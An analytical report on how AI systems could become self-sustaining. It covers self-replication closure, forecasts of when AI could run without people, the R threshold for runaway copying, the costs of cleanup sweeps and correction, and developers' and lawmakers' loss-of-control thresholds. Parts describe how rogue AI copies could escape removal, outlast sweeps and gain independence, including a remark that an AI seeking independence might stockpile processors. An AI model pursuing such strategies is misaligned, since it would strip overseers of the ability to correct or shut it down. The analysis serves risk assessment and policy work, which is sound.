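Raising closure from 95% to 99.9% allows 50 times as many copies from the same stock of outside parts. If the number of plants doubled every year, this would extend growth by only five and a half years, and the plants would still depend on outside parts until closure was complete.

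Repairs use imports too. If each plant had to replace a tenth of its parts every year, the original and its ten copies would together need 5.5 tonnes of imports a year just to keep working. With the stock gone, they would start to break down.

Mass is a poor guide to what is hard to make. Processors weigh so little that a plant might make 99.99% of its own parts by mass and still import every processor. If each copy of the plant needed 10 kilograms of processors, 50 tonnes would be enough for 5,000 copies. An AI system that wanted independence might therefore do well to stockpile processors and learn to make the heavy parts first, although people would have to make the processors in that stockpile.

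Closure can also rise over time. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely at first, and it would make a growing share of its own parts until it reached full closure. By then there would be between 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots and 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000. These figures come from simple modelling. Freitas (1981) thought existing automation technology already made it feasible to design a self-replicating lunar factory, but nobody has built one in the 45 years since.

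The world economy already makes all its own parts, but people do some of the work at almost every stage. For an AI system, that work is an outside input.

### Cotra's milestone and its stages

In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence described what Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would have to do. Just to avoid powering down, the AI systems would have to operate robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. They could add some copies by making their software more efficient, but to grow further, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations. Over centuries, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

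Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Cotra assumed that chip-makers, their suppliers and AI companies would race to automate their work, and doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, since the industry is lightly regulated and likes new technology.

The milestone is less useful as a warning of takeover than of extinction. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly seize and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work for them. For a time, it might also be impossible to tell whether the milestone had been reached, because it would be unclear whether the odd jobs people still did throughout the industry were essential.

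A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides the path to self-sustaining AI into stages, based on how much a sector's output would change if people stopped working in it.

| Stage | Effect on output if people stopped working |
|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Output stops |
| Adequacy | Output falls drastically, but machines can barely keep some of it going |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would without the AI systems |
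| Supremacy | Output rises, because people were only getting in the way |

Farming has not reached adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because no one would run the machines. Chess is past supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a computer's play.

Cotra applied the stages to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which includes chips, power and the equipment behind them. She thought AI research was close to adequacy and might already have reached it. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it. She expected adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Progress in research would then produce AI systems that learned physical skills from far less data.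 After that, automating production would mainly require building enough robots and other machines and putting AI systems to work throughout the industry.

Being able to make chips without people would not be enough for self-sufficiency, because the industry would also have to replace chips as fast as they failed. Suppose it could make only 1,000 chips a year for a fleet of 100,000. At Meta's failure rate, the fleet would lose about 9,100 chips in the first year and keep shrinking to about 11,000, when yearly failures would match the 1,000 chips made. Even that assumes the industry could also replace its robots and power stations as they wore out.

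An earlier study, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), estimated a much later date. It lists 21 technologies, such as self-repair, spare parts and energy supply, that AI systems would need to be "self-sustaining", Yamakawa's term for what Cotra calls self-sufficient. Yamakawa asked chatbots how hard each would be to develop and concluded that, without human help, full independence would probably take more than a century. The chatbots' answers are weak evidence, as Yamakawa acknowledges, and two runs with Google's Gemini disagreed about whether human help would make the technologies easier or harder to develop. But Yamakawa also notes that faster computers speed up software research much more than they speed up physical experiments, which is a reason to doubt Cotra's sequence.

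### The debate between Cotra and Lee

The magazine *Asterisk* invited Cotra to debate the milestone with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Cotra repeated that self-sufficiency was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

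Much of the disagreement is about robots. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful, and Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them is bad. If so, better AI models could make existing bodies useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Human bodies also work for decades and heal when cut. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

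Lee also argues that machines spread slowly even once they work. Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, seemed about to be everywhere six years before the debate, but they still aren't common. Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining failures would take to fix. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid prototype that can do everything people can and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

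Cotra asked whether a clear trend of production doubling every year would be a good basis for a forecast. Factories that started at 10,000 robots a year would have made about 5 million in total after nine years, and 100 million after a little over 13. Annual doubling therefore fits Cotra's forecast if a few million robots are enough, but not if the number needed is closer to Lee's. How long robots last matters as much as how many are made each year. If factories made 10,000 a year, about 100,000 would eventually be working at any time if each lasted ten years, but fewer than 200 if each lasted a week.

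They also disagreed about how many people a mostly automized industry would still need. Cotra suggested an intermediate milestone where perhaps a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI system tells them, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought something like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would take tens of millions of people. A robot might do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be at that mine for the other 1%. Jobs on telephone poles, in forests and in crawl spaces around the world would also need someone there, so a small group in one place could not do all the work.

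The number of people needed to keep AI systems running may matter more for human correction than the date the systems become fully self-sufficient. Cotra guessed that today's systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute it. Nobody could coerce or recruit that many in secret. Cotra pointed out that once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors or captives might keep the systems running against everyone else's wishes.

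Lee argued that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. In the NASA group's terms, Lee doubts that AI systems would have closure in information. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems to do this work because it would be profitable, and that future systems might also learn well enough to work out the missing knowledge by trial and error. The first reply holds only if companies automate those jobs while the experts are still there to learn from.

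Whether owners would automate their chip factories depends on the incentives. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that automating a factory run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, would be hugely profitable. Lee was less sure, because the owner would save some salaries but the factory might not run much faster. Machines probably do the routine jobs already, and people remain largely to fix machines that break. Cotra replied that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so there will be strong pressure to build more factories and find some way to staff them.

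Collier also pointed out that the incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain, because nobody earns a fortune by automating one obscure component. Cotra answered that general-purpose robotics would spread to such jobs, just as one language model learned to write code, essays and history answers at about the same time. Lee expects companies to keep using cheap specialised machines with a person nearby to load and repair them. A company that automates to save money has no reason to replace its last worker if a robot would cost more, even though replacing that worker would let the factory run without people. This favours Lee's view unless general-purpose robots become cheaper than people almost everywhere.

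Cotra's forecast doesn't depend entirely on robots. Very capable AI systems might direct people or robots in a laboratory to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria already copy themselves from common materials, so full closure is physically possible on a very small scale. Lee accepted that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thought it might take decades. People have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but still can't build a bird. Cotra found it hard to be confident that the probability of this route was very low, which explains part of the gap between the two forecasts.

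### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee agreed on more of the indicators than their forecasts might suggest.

| Indicator | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of robot hands | Wants to see how fast they improve, and whether cost or ignorance is the obstacle | Matters, but cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks |
| General-purpose robot control | No progress for a couple of years would make the forecast later | Faster progress than expected would make the forecast earlier |
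| Number of humanoid robots | Wants to track production | A rapid rise would be a sign of being wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing |
| Cost and ease of repair | Less central | Central |
| Automation of chip-making and power | Counts whether the machines are specialised or humanoid | Specialised machines would leave people with an essential role |
| Number of people AI systems still need | Wants someone to map the industry and follow the number as it falls | Expects it to stay large for a long time |

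Robot control has advanced quickly since then. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index, based on the odds that one system outscores another on the same test. The best system's odds rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of models built specifically for robots.

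This is evidence for Cotra's view that brains were holding robots back, since the scores rose when new models controlled the machines. A test in simulation also supports this view. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report, describes a language model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it properly. When the researchers told the model where to hold the pot, it lifted the pot with the same hands.

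The index measures relative skill, though, so a system can greatly improve its odds and still fail most of the time. Playground reports that on the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finishes only one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens. That works out to about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt, so most of the time and money goes to failed attempts. If the pace since September continued for a year, the success rate would reach about nine in ten, and the cost per success would fall to about $12. At the slower pace of the past two years, the success rate would reach only about a quarter.

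Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep its notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of the 100 test episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

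The tasks varied greatly in difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect scores for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and every model could walk to a goal without disturbing the packages. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes in 90 episodes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Lee would expect trouble with soft and slippery objects. The test also doesn't measure durability, because a simulated robot's motors never wear out.

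The best evidence from a real workplace comes from Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind released in November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. With a second model tracking the overall job, it controlled Apollo 2 humanoids on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate.

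Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the line moved, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the rate applies to each bracket and a robot handled one a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. A person could easily correct these failures, and Lee expects that arrangement to last. The robots also sorted parts for a factory that people ran and maintained.

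Robots are getting better at manual work, but unevenly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Google's new robot model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, both up from zero for its predecessor. Its success at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%. In July, the previous version could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Changing a bulb takes both steps, so if the two were independent, it would have managed the whole job about a third of the time. Replacing a failed chip or a worn bearing is harder than changing a bulb, and a mistake can destroy the part.

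These tests show progress on robot control and, to a lesser extent, robot hands. They provide almost no evidence on the indicators Lee cares about most, because none measured how long a robot lasts, what it costs to repair or whether another robot could repair it. They also can't show how many of the tens of millions of people are no longer needed. For example, a robot that sorts brackets perfectly would save a carmaker some wages but bring the chip and power industries no closer to running without people.

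Governments may also slow the growth in robot numbers. Many humanoid robots are made in China, and The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. Google makes the software but relies on other companies for the robots, so a better model can't make up for a shortage of them.

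## How sharp the transition is

People who worry about self-sustaining AI sometimes use "point of no return" for three different changes, as if a single event would end human correction. One is runaway copying, where an AI system's copies multiply faster than people remove them (R is above 1). Another is heavy reliance, where switching AI off would cause more harm than people could accept. The last is self-sufficiency, where AI systems and their machines no longer need people.

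### Three changes in different orders

Each of these can happen without the other two. The Conficker worm multiplied faster than people removed it, but nobody relied on it, and it ran on computers that people powered and repaired. A hospital might be unable to work without an AI system that has never copied itself. People on Earth could have done without the self-copying lunar factory that NASA's study group designed.

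The changes could also come many years apart. Zhou and Freeman thought small replicators that carry their own weights might be possible soon after the end of 2026. If, soon after they appeared, these replicators copied themselves faster than people could remove them, runaway copying would come before self-sufficiency by roughly ten years on Cotra's forecast and 50 on Lee's. Heavy reliance has no single date, because a payments company might reach it long before a school does.

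What people can do depends on whether copies begin to multiply before or after people come to rely on AI. If people could still live without AI, governments could close whole data centres to get rid of the copies. If people already relied on it, the same closures would stop hospitals and payments, so governments would act more slowly and less often. Copies would then last longer, which would raise R even if the copies themselves had not improved, so heavy reliance can help cause runaway copying.

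### The case for a sharp threshold

Copying takes many steps, so a small gain at each step can turn a shrinking population into a growing one. Suppose an agent must complete ten steps to make a copy and has time for five attempts before someone removes it. If it manages each step 80% of the time, and failures are independent, an attempt succeeds 11% of the time and R, the average number of copies each agent makes, is 0.54. At 90% per step, an attempt succeeds 35% of the time and R is 1.7. An evaluator who tested the steps separately would see each score rise by ten points and might not be alarmed.

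The long-run outcome also changes abruptly at R = 1. Below that value, the average number of copies that one escape ever produces, counting the original, is

1/(1 − R).

This gives an average of 2 copies at an R of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At 1 or above, only a shortage of machines or money limits the average.

Once copies have spread widely, a clean-up that misses a few can fail. If responders have a 99.9% chance of finding each copy, they have a 95% chance of finding all the copies when there are 50, but less than a 1% chance when there are 5,000. In the larger case, about five copies survive on average. If those doubled every four days and nobody removed them, there would be about 5,000 again after 40 days.

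People might also learn only afterwards that they had crossed the threshold. Most single escapes die out even when R is a little above 1, so the early evidence would look reassuring. The Medicare intrusion went unrecognised for eight weeks, even though the agent involved wasn't known to be hiding.

Stix and colleagues describe a related danger they call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, AI systems have, or could get, enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control, but nothing has yet triggered one. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could do so. Society might stay in this state for years without visible signs of trouble. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach it unless the economic and strategic pressure to use AI is managed more carefully. They also argue that solving alignment would not be enough, because nobody can guarantee that a system will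 never malfunction. People would have to keep preventing a loss of control indefinitely, using monitoring, limits on what systems can do, and emergency plans.

### The case for a gradual change

Crossing R = 1 makes little difference at first. In the worked example with five-day removal, R is 0.87. If the copies reproduced 20% faster, R would rise to 1.04, but the population would double only about every three months. Cutting the average removal time from 5 days to 4.5 would bring R back to 0.94. So a population that has just begun to grow is quite easy to push back into decline, if someone is watching it. Escapes can also give a warning before R reaches 1, since each one leaves more copies behind as R gets closer to 1.

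R also depends on where a copy runs, since one might last a day on a bank's network and years on a television box. The abilities that raise R develop unevenly. Some of the models Palisade tested could take control of a machine long before they could reliably install themselves on it, and none of the agents in the business experiments could earn enough to cover its own costs.

AI systems stop depending on people one input at a time. Anyone can already download the weights of open-weight models, and the Toronto worm got machines without paying for them. People still provide all the electricity and repairs. An AI system that no longer needed a developer would still need a power company, so people would lose some ways to correct it and keep others.

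Repeated clean-ups can eliminate a population of AI copies even if each one misses some. Copies that doubled every four days would multiply about 181-fold in 30 days. A monthly sweep that caught 99.9% of them would leave the population at about 18% of its previous size each time, and would eventually eliminate it. Sweeps that caught 99% would fail if done monthly but work if done every two weeks. This assumes that the survivors are no better at hiding than the copies people caught, which is doubtful for agents that can adapt.

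Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, watch networks and remove copies. If AI doubled the speed of both copying and removal, R would stay the same, but a growing population would grow twice as fast. In the worked example with seven-day removal, the doubling time would fall from 23 days to about 11, leaving officials half as long to decide. Defensive tools also protect only the people who install them, which is a problem when many of the vulnerable devices belong to households.

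A rogue population might stay small compared with the AI that people control. In 2024 the AI company xAI put 100,000 H100s in a single cluster, ten times METR's danger threshold for rogue agents. But a population that started on one H100 and doubled every 23 days would fill 100,000 of them in a little over a year. It would stay small only if something stopped it, such as difficulty in finding more machines. Size also matters less if each copy is very capable, since a few copies that could outwit everyone looking for them would not need large numbers. Counting copies misses this danger. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would address it.

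The two cases are partly compatible. R = 1 sharply divides the eventual outcomes, but people can cross it slowly and, for a while, cross back. Going back becomes much harder once there are more copies than responders can remove, or once the necessary measures would hurt people more than they will accept.

### Correction as a rising cost

A rough way to decide whether a correction is worth making is to compare its cost, C, with the harm it is expected to prevent. If the correction would work, it is worth making when

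C < pD,

where D is the harm the system would otherwise do and p is the probability that it would do it. The table shows how large D has to be to justify three corrections.

| Correction | Rough cost | Harm needed at a 10% chance | Harm needed at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close one agent's account | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Cut off Egypt's internet for five days, as in 2011 | $90 million | $900 million | $9 billion |
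| Cut off the world's internet for five days | $50 billion | $500 billion | $5 trillion |

The $100 is a guess at the cost of staff time. The worldwide figure assumes that a shutdown would cost the same share of output as Egypt's did, about 3%. That share is almost certainly too low, because much more of the economy now depends on the internet, and the Egyptian figure covers only direct costs.

Even so, a worldwide shutdown would cost far less than the lethal virus, which Stix and colleagues estimate would cost $120 trillion. A $50 billion shutdown that could prevent the virus would be worth ordering if the chance of a release were above about 1 in 2,400. If the shutdown cost 100 times as much, the chance would have to be above 1 in 24. But nobody could order it worldwide, and officials would probably disagree about the chance by far more than a factor of 100. A population of agents that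 did $1.4 billion of damage would not justify such a shutdown, even if the damage were certain.

The cost of correction rises gradually while responders can still choose their targets, as those targets grow from a single account to a whole hosting company. When responders can no longer tell the copies from ordinary users, the remaining options affect everyone on a network, and the cost jumps to millions or billions of dollars. Correction is then probably unaffordable for all but the worst harms. A larger population doesn't necessarily reach that point sooner. Ten thousand copies that all send the same unusual traffic might be cheaper to remove than 50 that look like small businesses.

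Heavy reliance on AI also makes it expensive to switch systems off, even when they are well identified. People can lower this cost in advance by keeping staff who can do the work without AI, or backup systems from another supplier. But both cost money every year, so a company whose competitors don't pay for them has a reason to give them up.

### Lines that developers drew and moved

Governments and companies have tried to set a threshold for acting before AI becomes very hard to correct. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union named autonomous replication and adaptation without human permission among the abilities that could pose severe risks. They agreed to work on identifying thresholds, and 16 companies promised to set their own. The governments did not decide how well a model would have to replicate before anyone had to act.

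The three leading developers each had a line that covered replication in 2023 or 2024. They have since moved it or dropped it.

| Developer | Earlier line | Replication in the later framework | Closest lines that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replication ability triggered stronger safeguards (2023) | No threshold (July 2026) | Sabotage by heavily relied-on AI systems; automated research |
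| OpenAI | Part of "model autonomy" (2023) | A subject for research (April 2025) | Cyberattacks; self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Running extra copies on rented hardware (2024) | No level (April 2026) | Stealth and situational awareness; automated research |

Anthropic set its first replication threshold partly as a placeholder, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), because it wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it had decided that replication at the level it originally had in mind would not require its next tier of safeguards, so it downgraded the threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

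The original line was also awkward to measure. A draft wording defined the ability to replicate as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. One online reader objected that, under this definition, a model would lack the ability whenever testers failed to elicit it. The reader wanted the policy to treat results on the tasks as evidence about the ability.

OpenAI's reason was instead that its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not mature enough. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches safeguards to a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Widespread replication could easily be impossible to remedy, so severity and measurability are probably the harder criteria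 for it to meet.

The definition OpenAI adopted is also narrow. It covers a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, but only if the model can do this without abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. Cyberattacks are one of those abilities, so a model that spread by breaking into computers, as Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm did, would fall under the cybersecurity rules. Those rules may well cover a model that is good at hacking, but their thresholds measure attacks, not how long the copies last.

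In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that a company is bound to fail if it defends only against moves it can describe in detail, especially with autonomous replication. This objection is serious when systems can find routes their developers did not foresee. However, staff have little idea what to measure or which safeguards would help if a threshold isn't tied to a clear threat.

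Developers have also shifted their attention to what AI systems might do inside the companies that build them. Anthropic now has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Because this threshold depends partly on how people use a system, it is closer to a test of heavy reliance than the old replication threshold was. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a level for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

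Google's change was only partly a retreat. In September 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment levels as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The April 2026 version requires periodic risk assessments for a model that reaches the stealth level, including when Google uses it internally for high-risk work. It still allows Google to develop the model further without such an assessment.

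Automated AI research has become the main threshold for both Anthropic and Google, because a sudden acceleration in research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. This threshold is no easier to define. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research while other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

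Competition has weakened the lines as well. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, prefers this honesty to commitments that a company would not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

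A developer can also move a line because its model has reached it. In 2025, OpenAI's framework required the company to stop developing any model that reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework after finding that Astra, a forthcoming system, might have reached that level. Knowing more about the danger can help a company write a better rule, but a company with a nearly finished model also has a strong reason to make the rule easier to meet.

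METR gave its replication threshold lower priority too. Its researchers disagree about how far the least capable rogue agents could spread, which makes it hard to choose the level of ability that should count as dangerous.

R is hard to determine partly because it depends on two rates, and a developer can test only one of them. Laboratory tests can measure how well a model copies itself, but not how quickly hosting companies, police and households around the world would remove the copies. The same model could be below the threshold when responders are well prepared and above it when they are not.

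### What the law counts as losing control

Laws avoid this problem by referring mostly to outcomes. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. One route it lists is a model evading its developer's or user's control. For a loss of control to be reportable under its definition, the incident must cause death or injury, so property damage alone isn't enough. The EU code's definition of loss of control doesn't require anyone to be hurt, and the code names self-replication as one possible source of the risk.

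OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the two approaches as alternatives. It covers an inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, evasion of a developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Stix and colleagues quote a still broader definition, from a 2025 bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that includes a system acting contrary to its instructions or beyond its intended scope.

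The table applies four definitions to two events that have happened and one that has not.

| Definition | Operator buys eggs without asking | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Copies spread that nobody can remove, but they injure no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| EU code | Probably not | Arguably | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | Yes |
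| SB 53's reportable loss of control | No | No | No |

Some of SB 53's other categories of reportable incident might cover the copies. But under its loss-of-control category, the first report might come only after there were enough copies to hurt someone. Under the bill, by contrast, an office that received a report about every unauthorised purchase could overlook a serious one.

### "Capable of avoiding being deactivated"

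Forecasters have had the same difficulty with words. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a project in which people worried about AI and sceptics tried to find out why their forecasts differed. Part of the disagreement was over whether METR would find, before 2030, that AI systems had certain autonomous abilities. One condition was that the systems be "capable of avoiding being deactivated", meaning that they could successfully resist shutdown attempts outside a controlled environment.

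An online reader pointed out that self-sustaining AI could mean two very different systems. One would rent servers from several cloud companies, using various payment methods, and start a new copy whenever somebody shut one down. The other would break into secured private computing clusters and run across them with no central point. The reader thought the second would be much harder for a leading model that needs specialised hardware, and that the same work would take a team of engineers if people did it.

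Suppose two forecasters both think the cloud version has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and the cluster version a 10% chance. If each gives a forecast with a different version in mind, they will appear to disagree by 50 percentage points even though they believe the same things. The two versions also call for different responses. Cloud companies could do a lot about the first by checking their customers and sharing information, but little about the second.

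The criterion is also unclear about whether an individual copy or the population has to survive. In the worked example with seven-day removal, no copy avoids deactivation for long, but the population still doubles about every 23 days. An evaluator would conclude that the system had failed the test if they followed individual copies, but passed if they counted all of them.

"Successfully" also doesn't specify a length of time. On the German wiki, a backup page protected one agent's work for a while. The Conficker worm survived for years with no intelligence, so it would meet the criterion read literally, while many capable agents would fail it. A usable version would have to state who is trying to shut the system down, how long they have, and how much damage they are willing to do. An agent that could outlast one hosting company's abuse team might not last a day against a government willing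 to disconnect the country from the internet.
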